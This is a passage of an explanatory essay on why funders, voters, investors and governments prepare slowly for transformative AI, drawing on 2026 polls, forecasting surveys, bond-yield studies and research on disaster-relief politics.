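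Coefficient Giving expected to give $10–30 million for work on health and wellbeing in a world transformed by AI, particularly in poorer countries, according to ASU's *Funding Opportunity*, a notice to staff at Arizona State University. Even $10 million is more than twice what Forethought asked for. The funder asked how aid priorities should change, how poorer countries could cope with lost jobs, and how AI-designed medicines would reach people who cannot pay for them. It did not want new AI tools. Grants could range from less than $100,000 to more than $1 million, and the funder reviewed applications as they arrived.

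This money will probably help most in subjects that universities already know how to judge. An economist who studies AI and wages has data, journals and colleagues who can tell good work from bad. Someone who wants to spend five years studying the rights of digital minds still has very little of this support, and nobody has offered anything like $250 million for research on that subject.

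## Attention in news coverage, polls and experiments

Research on digital minds may get little money partly because few donors, editors or officials think about it. The future of AI competes with prices, wars and other news for their limited time. If scarce attention is the main reason for weak preparation, AI should rank low whenever people have to choose between issues, and preparation should increase once AI gets more attention.

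### Why a distant danger keeps losing

In 1971, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so more information makes attention scarcer.

Suppose a minister receives 60 briefing papers a week, has time to read 20, and picks those about problems that could cause trouble by Friday. The minister reads a paper on a hospital strike but not one on what AI might do in 2031. Another 60 papers arrive the next Monday, and leaving the AI paper for another week still does no visible harm. The minister will keep putting it off until the danger is close, even if they believe it is the most important paper in the pile.

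The economist Anthony Downs described how attention to a problem changes over time in a 1972 essay on environmental politics. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. Experts know about the problem, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, and many are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People find out what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
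4. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. Attention stays low, with occasional revivals, but organisations founded during the alarm usually carry on.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if it came from arrangements that benefited many people, and if it was not exciting in itself. The danger of losing control of AI meets the first two conditions, since it has few victims so far and comes from products that people like using. It doesn't really meet the third, because human extinction is a dramatic prospect and each new model or incident gives reporters another story. Attention to AI may therefore last longer than it would in the cycle Downs described.

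We would therefore expect a risk that is abstract, delayed and mostly without victims to get less news coverage than products anyone can try today. We would also expect many people to worry about the risk without letting it decide their vote, and the risk to rise on the agenda mainly after incidents. Capability development has an advantage because customers and investors will pay for it whether or not voters are thinking about AI.

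### News about products

Studies of older news coverage support the prediction about products. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government.

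Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho found a similar pattern in five American newspapers between 2009 and 2018. Business and technology were the main topics, and articles mentioned AI's benefits more often than its risks. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found that 30 years of New York Times coverage of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI had grown in the years before their 2017 paper.

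All three studies are older than ChatGPT, so they don't show how newspapers divided their coverage in 2026. Counting articles by topic also misses a good deal. A story about a product launch may include a long warning from a safety researcher, and readers may remember a short article about extinction longer than a dozen about new phones. The counts also don't show that the balance was wrong, because most of what happened in AI in 2018 was companies making things.

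### Concern and priority

Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

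People can tell a pollster that human control of AI is important without giving up anything else they want. Other polls compare AI with other issues. AP-NORC ran one in October, before the midterm elections. Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) report different questions from that poll. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff predicted which issues would matter most to voters. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks which problems Americans name when they aren't given a list.

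| Question, in 2026 | Issues a person could choose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is it highly important that the government keep AI under human control? (September) | No choice between issues | About 80% |
| Should new AI laws be one of Congress's highest priorities? (October) | Several | About 40% |
| Is AI one of the most important issues in your vote? (October) | Several | 35% |
| Which issues will matter most to voters? (congressional staff, April) | Three | 6% |
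| What is the most important problem facing the country? (April to September) | Whatever comes to mind | Never above 1%, for all computer technology |

Fewer people choose AI when they have to limit their choices. Even the 35% for AI is less impressive than it looks, because people in that poll could choose many issues. The economy got 85%, the cost of living 84%, health care 69% and the Iran war 64%. With AI, these add up to 337%, so the average person chose more than three of the five. The staff could choose at most three, and 93% of them chose inflation and the cost of living.

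The different groups and dates explain some of the drop. Congressional staff were guessing what other people cared about, six months before the election. But *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found much the same order in Gallup's own October survey, with the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top.

In Ipsos's polling, more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI and wanted its development to slow down, but they did not bring it up when pollsters asked what was on their minds. Alec Tyson, the lead pollster at Ipsos Public Affairs, explained this gap much as Simon would have. In an article reproduced as techyes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026), he said that there is only "a certain amount of oxygen" for top issues and that a new issue needs to be a powerful concern to become one.

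### How far AI rose during the year

Gallup's 1% is probably a little too low, because Gallup has no separate category for AI and might record someone who fears losing a job to AI under unemployment. Labels can matter a lot in this kind of poll. According to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a report on the public's priorities for the coming year, the share of Americans who named inflation fell from 29% to 17% between December 2024 and December 2025, while the share who named the cost of living or their personal finances rose from 8% to 18%. Many in the second group were surely worried about inflation too, but used a different word for it.

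But a better label would not make AI a leading issue. In Napolitan News Service's February *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), voters described the most important political issue in their own words. Climate had its own line in the results with only 1%, and AI did not have one.

It is hard to say how much AI's priority rose between 2025 and late 2026. In December 2025, AP-NORC asked people to name up to five problems for the government to work on. AI was not among the ten most common answers, the tenth of which was taxes, at 13%. This result can't be compared directly with the 35% from October 2026, because people in December had to think of AI themselves, while those in October were asked about it.

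Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, but that its importance had risen more over the past year than that of any other issue. An issue near the bottom has plenty of room to rise, so most voters may still care much more about something else. Gallup's figure stayed at or below 1% through the spring and summer, although rounding to whole percentages would hide a rise from, say, 0.6% to 1.4%.

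Public attention to an issue can also fall as quickly as it rises. AP-NORC found that 2% of Americans named abortion or women's rights as a priority in 2020, before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The figure was 16% in December 2024 and 4% a year later. In the Napolitan surveys, the share of voters who named ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, went from 5% to 13% and back to 6% in four weeks at the start of 2026. Passing a law or setting up an agency takes far longer than that, so supporters need to act quickly while attention is high or find backers who will still care afterwards.

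### Data centres and other nearby harms

People pay more attention to AI when it affects the place where they live. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 72% of respondents opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that public acceptance of AI is tested once the technology "acquires a physical address".

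Concern about AI's effects on the environment had also grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot easily picture themselves in the story. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of these researchers work for advocacy and communications groups, so they have an interest in finding effective messages, but also some practical experience of which ones fail.

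More attention to nearby harms will not necessarily lead to better preparation for distant ones. A county that blocks a data centre may protect its water supply and electricity prices, but that does not help hospitals resist cyberattacks, and the developer can often build somewhere else. The share of voters who call AI an important issue is also a poor measure of demand for preparedness, because it includes people who fear extinction, people who fear higher electricity bills, and perhaps some who want AI to develop faster.

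### Whether one worry about AI crowds out another

If attention is scarce, worries about AI might compete with each other as well as with worries about food prices. Some critics claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were shown news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

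The sample is large, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results. But a person can tick "very concerned" for both dangers without having to trade one off against the other. A stricter test would have participants divide 100 points or a sum of money between the two dangers. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, not of years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

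Newspapers and regulators have to make choices that participants in the experiments could avoid. The September 2026 overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make existing harms less visible.

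Even in an institution, the two subjects need not compete for long. Suppose a regulator has ten AI specialists, five of whom work on discrimination. If alarm about extinction persuades the government to pay for 30 specialists, and the share working on discrimination falls from half to 30%, their number still rises from five to nine. If the government pays for no more specialists and the regulator moves two of the five to extinction risks, only three still work on discrimination. Distraction is therefore most likely where budgets are fixed.

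*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the optimistic view that concern about one danger of AI usually strengthens concern about others. Some measures address more than one danger. Government staff who can test a model for bias could learn to test it for dangerous abilities, and an independent audit can cover both.

The distraction argument's account of cause and effect is also questionable. One version holds that talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment and draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and argue for self-regulation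 could distract from current harms. But critics would still need to show that talk of extinction gave these executives their influence.

### What developers choose to measure

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Examples include MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and SWE-bench, which uses real software problems. Far fewer results are available for responsible-AI benchmarks, the index's term for tests of subjects such as safety, fairness and factual accuracy. Testing of this kind is increasing, but more slowly than AI is advancing.

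AI News reports that most of the entries for safety and responsibility benchmarks in the index's comparison of models are empty. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with published results on more than two of these benchmarks. GPT-5.2 was the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model gives useful answers to requests it should refuse.

A developer may have tested a model even if its entry is empty. Companies run many safety tests themselves and describe some of them in long documents when they release a model. Outsiders cannot easily compare the results, because each company chooses different tests and reports them differently. The two models with the most notable entries date from late 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best models a year later.

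A reporter covering a model's launch can find out within minutes how much better it is than its rivals at writing software, but may find no comparable figure for its safety. This is probably due more to incentives than to forgetfulness, since a high capability score attracts customers, while a safety score that anyone can compare may embarrass the company. Without such figures, editors, buyers and ministers find it harder to notice a problem.

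### From alarm to opportunity

On 26 January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay about AI's dangers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei thought that worry about AI had peaked in 2023 and 2024, when some of the least sensible people got the most attention, often through sensational social media posts. In his view, they sounded religious or like science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash had been inevitable. By 2025–26, he wrote, "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions."

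This looks like the fourth stage of Downs's cycle, but Downs thought people lose interest once they learn what a solution costs, while Amodei blames the way some people argued. Amodei also feared that the issue would become polarised and therefore gridlocked. The September polls show little sign of polarisation among voters, since most Republicans and most Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, though politicians may well be more divided.

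Amodei was giving his impression, not a measurement, and he had a stake in the matter as the head of a company that sells AI and wants to influence its regulation. But if he was right about January, political fashion had changed again by September, when he was calling for slower development himself and several of his rivals agreed. A government project that needs three years of steady support could easily go through two or three such changes before it is finished.

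The organisations that governments founded during the alarm about AI in 2023 have lasted so far, as Downs would have expected, but the American centre for testing AI was still very small in 2025.

### More attention in 2026

AI's dangers had become much more prominent by autumn 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that the fear that AI could escape human control had become more pressing, and that data centres had become prominent in major election races. Charitable grants for AI safety and related work also grew quickly. This partly fits an explanation based on attention.

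The two largest funders, Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, had made their big spending plans by May, so the calls for a slowdown that drew so much attention in September cannot have prompted those plans. Wider public interest also does little to ease the shortage of grantmakers, at least in the short term.

Scarce attention is an even weaker explanation for some of the government's choices. President Trump was aware of the issue, but he publicly opposed slowing AI development because he feared that China would gain an advantage. In the September AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, so a lack of public concern does not explain his position either.

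Voters may also care about a problem but not press politicians to solve it, because they expect nothing to come of it. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one. The previous December, only 11% were extremely or very confident that the federal government could make progress on the country's important problems. More news coverage of AI would do little to move voters who already worry about it but don't expect the government to act.

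Inattention is a better explanation for neglect when hardly anyone objects to a measure or acts on it. Few politicians oppose better cyber defences for hospitals, for example, and few people have any opinion about legal protection for digital minds. But hospitals' defences cost money, so tight budgets could also explain why they are neglected.

A few months is also too short to test how governments respond, because officials who became interested in September would barely have drafted a budget by December. If new safety laws and well-staffed agencies appeared in 2027, the attention explanation would look considerably stronger.

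## Forecasts compared with actual plans

People can pay attention to AI, expect it to change almost everything, and still not plan for it. A worker might tell a pollster that AI will soon outperform most scientists while still paying into a pension that starts in 2060. If this is common, more news coverage and better forecasts won't lead to much more preparation. But the gap between forecasts and plans is easy to exaggerate, because a sensible plan for an uncertain event often looks much like a plan for ordinary times.

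### What people forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) what they expect from AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the institute's survey from 20 April to 11 May. One question described a commercial AI system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected the system in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

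The experts also gave a 25% chance of reaching the milestone by 2039, well before 2050, again assuming that it comes this century. Multiplying this by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance within 13 years. On another question, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the invention of agriculture.

The public expected less of AI than the experts did. On a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, the public's average forecast for 2040 was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06.

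Answers like these depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, which explains part of the difference. But even asking about the same milestone in a different way can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

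### Planning for an early date

Whether to prepare now depends more on the chance of an early date than on the median date. Suppose a state government could spend $20 million on a benefits system that can handle five times the usual number of claims. Officials think AI has a 10% chance of putting huge numbers of people out of work within ten years. If that happened, the system would prevent $500 million of harm from late payments, evictions and debt.

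The expected benefit is 10% × $500 million = $50 million, so the system is worth building. It would be worth building at any chance above 4%, because 4% of $500 million is $20 million, which is the system's cost. The officials could believe that mass unemployment will most likely come after 2050, or never, and still decide to build it.

A 10% chance would not justify building the system if it cost $60 million. The state would also do better to wait if it could build the system just as well after the layoffs began.

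### Interest rates and rapid growth

Investors lose money when their forecasts are wrong, so bond markets are a stricter test of belief than surveys. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People who expect to be either ten times richer or dead by 2040 have little reason to save today, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

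A simple version of the argument is

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ

- r is the long-term real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.
- ρ is impatience, or how much people prefer spending now to spending later.
- γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. Economists call it risk aversion, because in simple models the same number determines how much people dislike gambles.
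- g is the yearly growth of consumption.
- δ is the yearly chance of extinction.

If impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the benchmark that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 2% but the chance of extinction is 5% each year, the rate is 8%.

Real rates in 2026 were high by recent standards but far below 31%. In August, the US government sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds that pay 2.973% a year above inflation, the highest rate in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The average in Multpl's *30 year real interest rate* (2026) was 1.14%. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Even the ordinary 30-year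 yield, which also compensates lenders for inflation, was only 5.295% in late November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the argument, concluded in March that investors were not very confident of anything like 30% growth within the next 20 or 30 years, but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% growth (interview in Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

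Smaller probabilities are just as hard to detect. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 10% chance of a transformation before a ten-year bond matures. In the most extreme case, repayment would then be worthless, because everyone would either be dead or have everything they wanted. To compensate the lender, the borrower has to promise 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much. Over ten years, that adds only about 1.1 percentage points to the yearly rate. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities, starting from a rate of 3%.

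| Chance of a transformation before the bond matures | Added to a ten-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 7.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 80% | 18.0 points | 5.7 points |

Investors who were 80% sure of a transformation within ten years would demand far higher rates than they do, but a 10% chance would add only about 1.1 points. The ten-year real yield was 1.843% in November 2025, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025), and it had risen by about that much in a year.

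AI probably caused little of that rise. Tipswatch attributes the increase in real yields during 2026 mostly to an inflation shock, and Halperin thinks companies' borrowing for data centres has probably also pushed rates up. But the comparison shows that investors could consider rapid AI progress likely enough to justify planning for it without this being detectable in bond yields. Moderate interest rates are therefore not a good reason for a government to ignore the possibility.

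### When fast growth leaves rates low

Some evidence supports the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth. They also found a link between expected growth and real rates across more countries, though none of this data includes growth anywhere near 30%.

The best evidence on the risk of death comes from individuals. In an earlier version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe a study in Malawi in which people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which greatly shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

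Investors could expect rapid growth and still not push up interest rates, for at least three reasons. One is that growth may bring new products as well as more of the old ones. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If people expect AI to invent a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to their lives, they may save more today to afford it.

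The gains may also go to people who don't buy many bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to near zero. If AI makes shareholders rich and threatens everyone else's wages, workers will want safe savings. Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors have the most influence on asset prices, and that 30% growth could hardly happen without benefits across the economy. The second point seems right for 30% growth, but less so for 11%.

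Uncertainty can have a similar effect, because people save more when they don't know what will happen to their incomes. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that expected long-term growth would have to be about 7% a year to justify the capital expenditure of five large technology companies. By the simple formula, going from 2% growth to 7% should raise interest rates by five points if risk aversion is 1. In the paper's model, which assumes higher risk aversion, the safe rate rises by only about half a point because the growth is so uncertain.

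This suggests that the companies buying chips and the investors buying bonds may disagree less than they seem to. But the companies could be wrong about their future profits. Wachter and Wachter also rely partly on the industry's forecasts, so their 7% is not independent evidence that rapid growth is coming.

### Bond yields around new models

Researchers can also study investors' beliefs by looking at how bond yields change when a company releases a new AI model. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, first did this with releases from 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term yields fell. In the simplest models, such a fall means that investors came to expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. A 2025 Marginal Revolution blog post with the same title answered the question with "No".

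In July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi published a revision of their study covering 30 release dates at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025, twice as many releases as MIT Sloan reported for the original. They measured how bond yields changed from some weeks before each release to some weeks after, then repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Around the actual releases, yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks.

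With random dates in place of the release dates, a change this large would appear within 15 trading days about 4% of the time and within 30 trading days about 13% of the time, after adjusting for the number of different bonds tested. The result is therefore fairly strong for the shorter period and weak for the longer one.

They also sorted the releases by how the median forecast date for general AI changed on the forecasting website Metaculus. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where it moved earlier. This makes coincidence less likely, though the result is no longer statistically significant if certain groups of two or three dates are left out.

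In the simple model, the average release lowered investors' forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over 30 releases. A decline is a strange response to three years of rapid progress, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations, including models like Maresca's and the possibility that AI makes rich households richer, so that they save more and buy more bonds.

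Better AI might also make government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. If this were the main explanation, the price of insurance against a US default should fall when good models come out, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of this kind.

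Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep under their own control, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors may expect downloadable models to spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's explanation, but there are surely other possible reasons.

Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their evidence supports this conclusion better than the 2025 answer of "No", because new models appear to affect the price of bonds with no direct connection to AI. The evidence can't show whether investors expect a boom, a disaster or just a shift of income towards the rich.

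### Government budget projections

Governments publish their long-term expectations in budget projections, such as those the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares for US lawmakers. In the CBO baseline that Kung and colleagues use, federal debt rises from 100% of GDP to 172% by 2055. If annual productivity growth were half a percentage point higher, they calculate, debt would level off near 124%. They describe that rate as modestly above the average since 2000, so the baseline must assume productivity growth no faster than Americans are used to.

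A cautious baseline is reasonable. If the CBO assumed an AI boom, almost any tax cut would look affordable, and Congress might spend the extra revenue before it arrived. Kung and colleagues note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 helped use up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years.

But the baseline describes only one path, so it is a poor guide to what lawmakers should prepare for. An AI boom could also strain the budget. Kung and colleagues assume that tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy, but the federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on personal income and wages. If AI moved a large share of income from workers to companies, revenue could grow more slowly than the economy just as more people needed help. A few alternative projections for different kinds of AI progress would cost very little, and lawmakers could use them without agreeing on which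 was most likely.

### How believers plan their work and savings

Some people who expect advanced AI soon have changed their personal plans. In August 2025, The Atlantic reported that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was not putting money into a retirement account because he did not expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a similar reason but also allowed for a future in which machines do all the work.

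Soares and Hendrycks are unusual even among people who worry about AI, and someone less certain should save almost normally. Suppose a worker would ordinarily save 20% of their income for retirement, but thinks there is a 10% chance that savings will be useless by then because everyone will be either dead or rich. Under a standard model of saving, they should save about 18%. At a 50% chance they should save about 11%, and at a 90% chance only 2%. The model assumes that doubling a person's spending is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. Someone who talks constantly about AI and still pays into a pension may therefore be consistent.

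People can change their work more easily than their savings. Halperin said that people in San Francisco were moving tens of billions of dollars, changing careers and building organisations because they expected something like another industrial revolution soon. These people are acting on their forecasts, but much of the money goes into building AI, since a belief in rapid progress makes an AI company look like a good investment as well as a danger. The same forecast can lead one engineer to join a safety team and another to join a start-up.

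Chow and colleagues argued that anyone who thought investors were underestimating AI could borrow cheaply and give the money to safety research, or bet that real interest rates would rise. The 30-year real rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to almost 3% by August 2026, and a bond bought at the earlier rate would have lost about a quarter of its value after inflation. Anyone who bet against such bonds did well, but most of the profit apparently came from inflation rather than AI.

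Few believers make this bet, but they may still be sincere. Ordinary people can't easily borrow at the government's rate, and someone who expects extinction gains nothing from a bet that pays out too late for them to spend the money.

### Why plans lag behind forecasts

Disbelief is the simplest explanation, and for much of the public it is probably correct. On average, the public expects AI's impact by 2040 to be closer to that of credit cards than that of electricity, so many people don't expect drastic change. Disbelief doesn't explain the behaviour of experts who see a one-in-three chance that AI will matter as much as agriculture by 2040. They may not believe their survey answers firmly enough to change a budget, but the movement of money and careers in San Francisco suggests that many people do believe their own forecasts.

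Uncertainty explains more, since it can account for moderate interest rates and for why people who expect rapid AI progress still have pensions. It is a good reason not to base every plan on one date, but the example of the benefits system shows that it is a poor reason to skip cheap measures. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

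Psychologists have found that people also underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage, a mistake known as exponential growth bias. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people numbers and graphs that grew this way and asked them to guess later values. Often, two-thirds of the participants guessed less than a tenth of the correct value. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, the tenth number is about 22,000, so an answer of 2,000 would have been typical. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

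The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may have made a similar mistake about the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and estimates the length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey began in April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

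Going from there to eight hours takes less than one and a half doublings. If each doubling took a year, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Some respondents may have expected progress to stall, and members of the public may never have heard of METR, so bias is only one possible reason for the late dates.

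Exponential growth bias mostly explains why people forecast late dates, not why they fail to act on early ones. But it could affect the plans of someone whose forecast is right. If AI's abilities double every year and reach the level that causes serious disruption in 2032, they will be at only a quarter of that level in 2030. An official who expects steady progress might decide that year that there is plenty of time.

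People may also think that their own planning changes nothing. This would explain why people who expect rapid AI progress change jobs or buy shares, which benefit them directly, while few ask their city council to prepare for mass unemployment. A single voter is probably right that one letter will make little difference, but a foundation with $1 billion to give away, or the head of a hospital, can make a larger one.

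Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers make little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change it. They recommend that forecasters estimate how the chance would differ under different decisions. An estimate that AI-assisted hackers have a 20% chance of shutting down a hospital may alarm its managers without helping them decide what to do. If the estimate is 20% without offline backups and 5% with them, the managers can work out what the backups are worth, regardless of when they think AI will overtake people.

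## Why governments prepare late

If voters reward rescue more than prevention, governments could prepare late for AI even when officials accept the forecasts. For example, a minister who pays for a hospital's offline backups may get no credit when hackers fail to shut the hospital down, but can point to emergency money sent after a shutdown.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this idea in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They compared US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with natural disaster damage and federal spending in each county over the three years before each election. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican doesn't distort the result.

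Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. At that rate, about $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

Presidents also sent more relief to counties that had supported them, which could make relief look better at winning votes than it was. Healy and Malhotra dealt with this by including each county's previous vote in the calculation.

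The government's spending matched these incentives. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief, and by 2004 it spent only 5 cents.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated what this cost the public. When preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the extra 1% prevented about $49.4 million of damage and cost $6.7 million. Each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. The total rises to about $15 when later cycles are included, though the benefits shrink over time as flood walls and training go out of date.

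The $15 estimate is very uncertain. The margin of error on the 0.105% alone gives a range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably do less good, because governments tend to pay for the most urgent ones first. But even preventing $3 of damage for each dollar spent would be a good return.

Short memories alone don't explain how voters behaved, since relief had about the same effect whether Healy and Malhotra counted only the last year before an election or all three. Voters rewarded payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but not shared benefits such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so we can't tell from the study whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went to them directly. If they would, politicians may find it easier to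 fund retraining grants than tests of AI models.

Later research makes voters look less foolish. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) shows that disasters can change how perfectly rational people vote, because a disaster gives them new information about the politicians in charge. Voters can see how a president handles a flood, but they learn very little from a grant for storm drains. *Retrospection, Fairness, and Economic Shocks* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2022) reports a survey experiment in which Americans' judgements of disaster relief reflected their ideas of fairness. These results don't give politicians a better reason to prepare, but they do suggest that voters might reward preparation more if someone they trusted measured it and published the results.

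### Money that arrives after an outbreak

In 2017 an international working group set up with the World Bank's support described spending on pandemics as a cycle of "panic and neglect". American grants to state and local health departments are an example. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress expanded their main emergency-preparedness programme to about $940 million in 2002. By 2020 it had shrunk to $675 million, according to figures compiled by Trust for America's Health, a public-health nonprofit. After inflation, that is a cut of about half.

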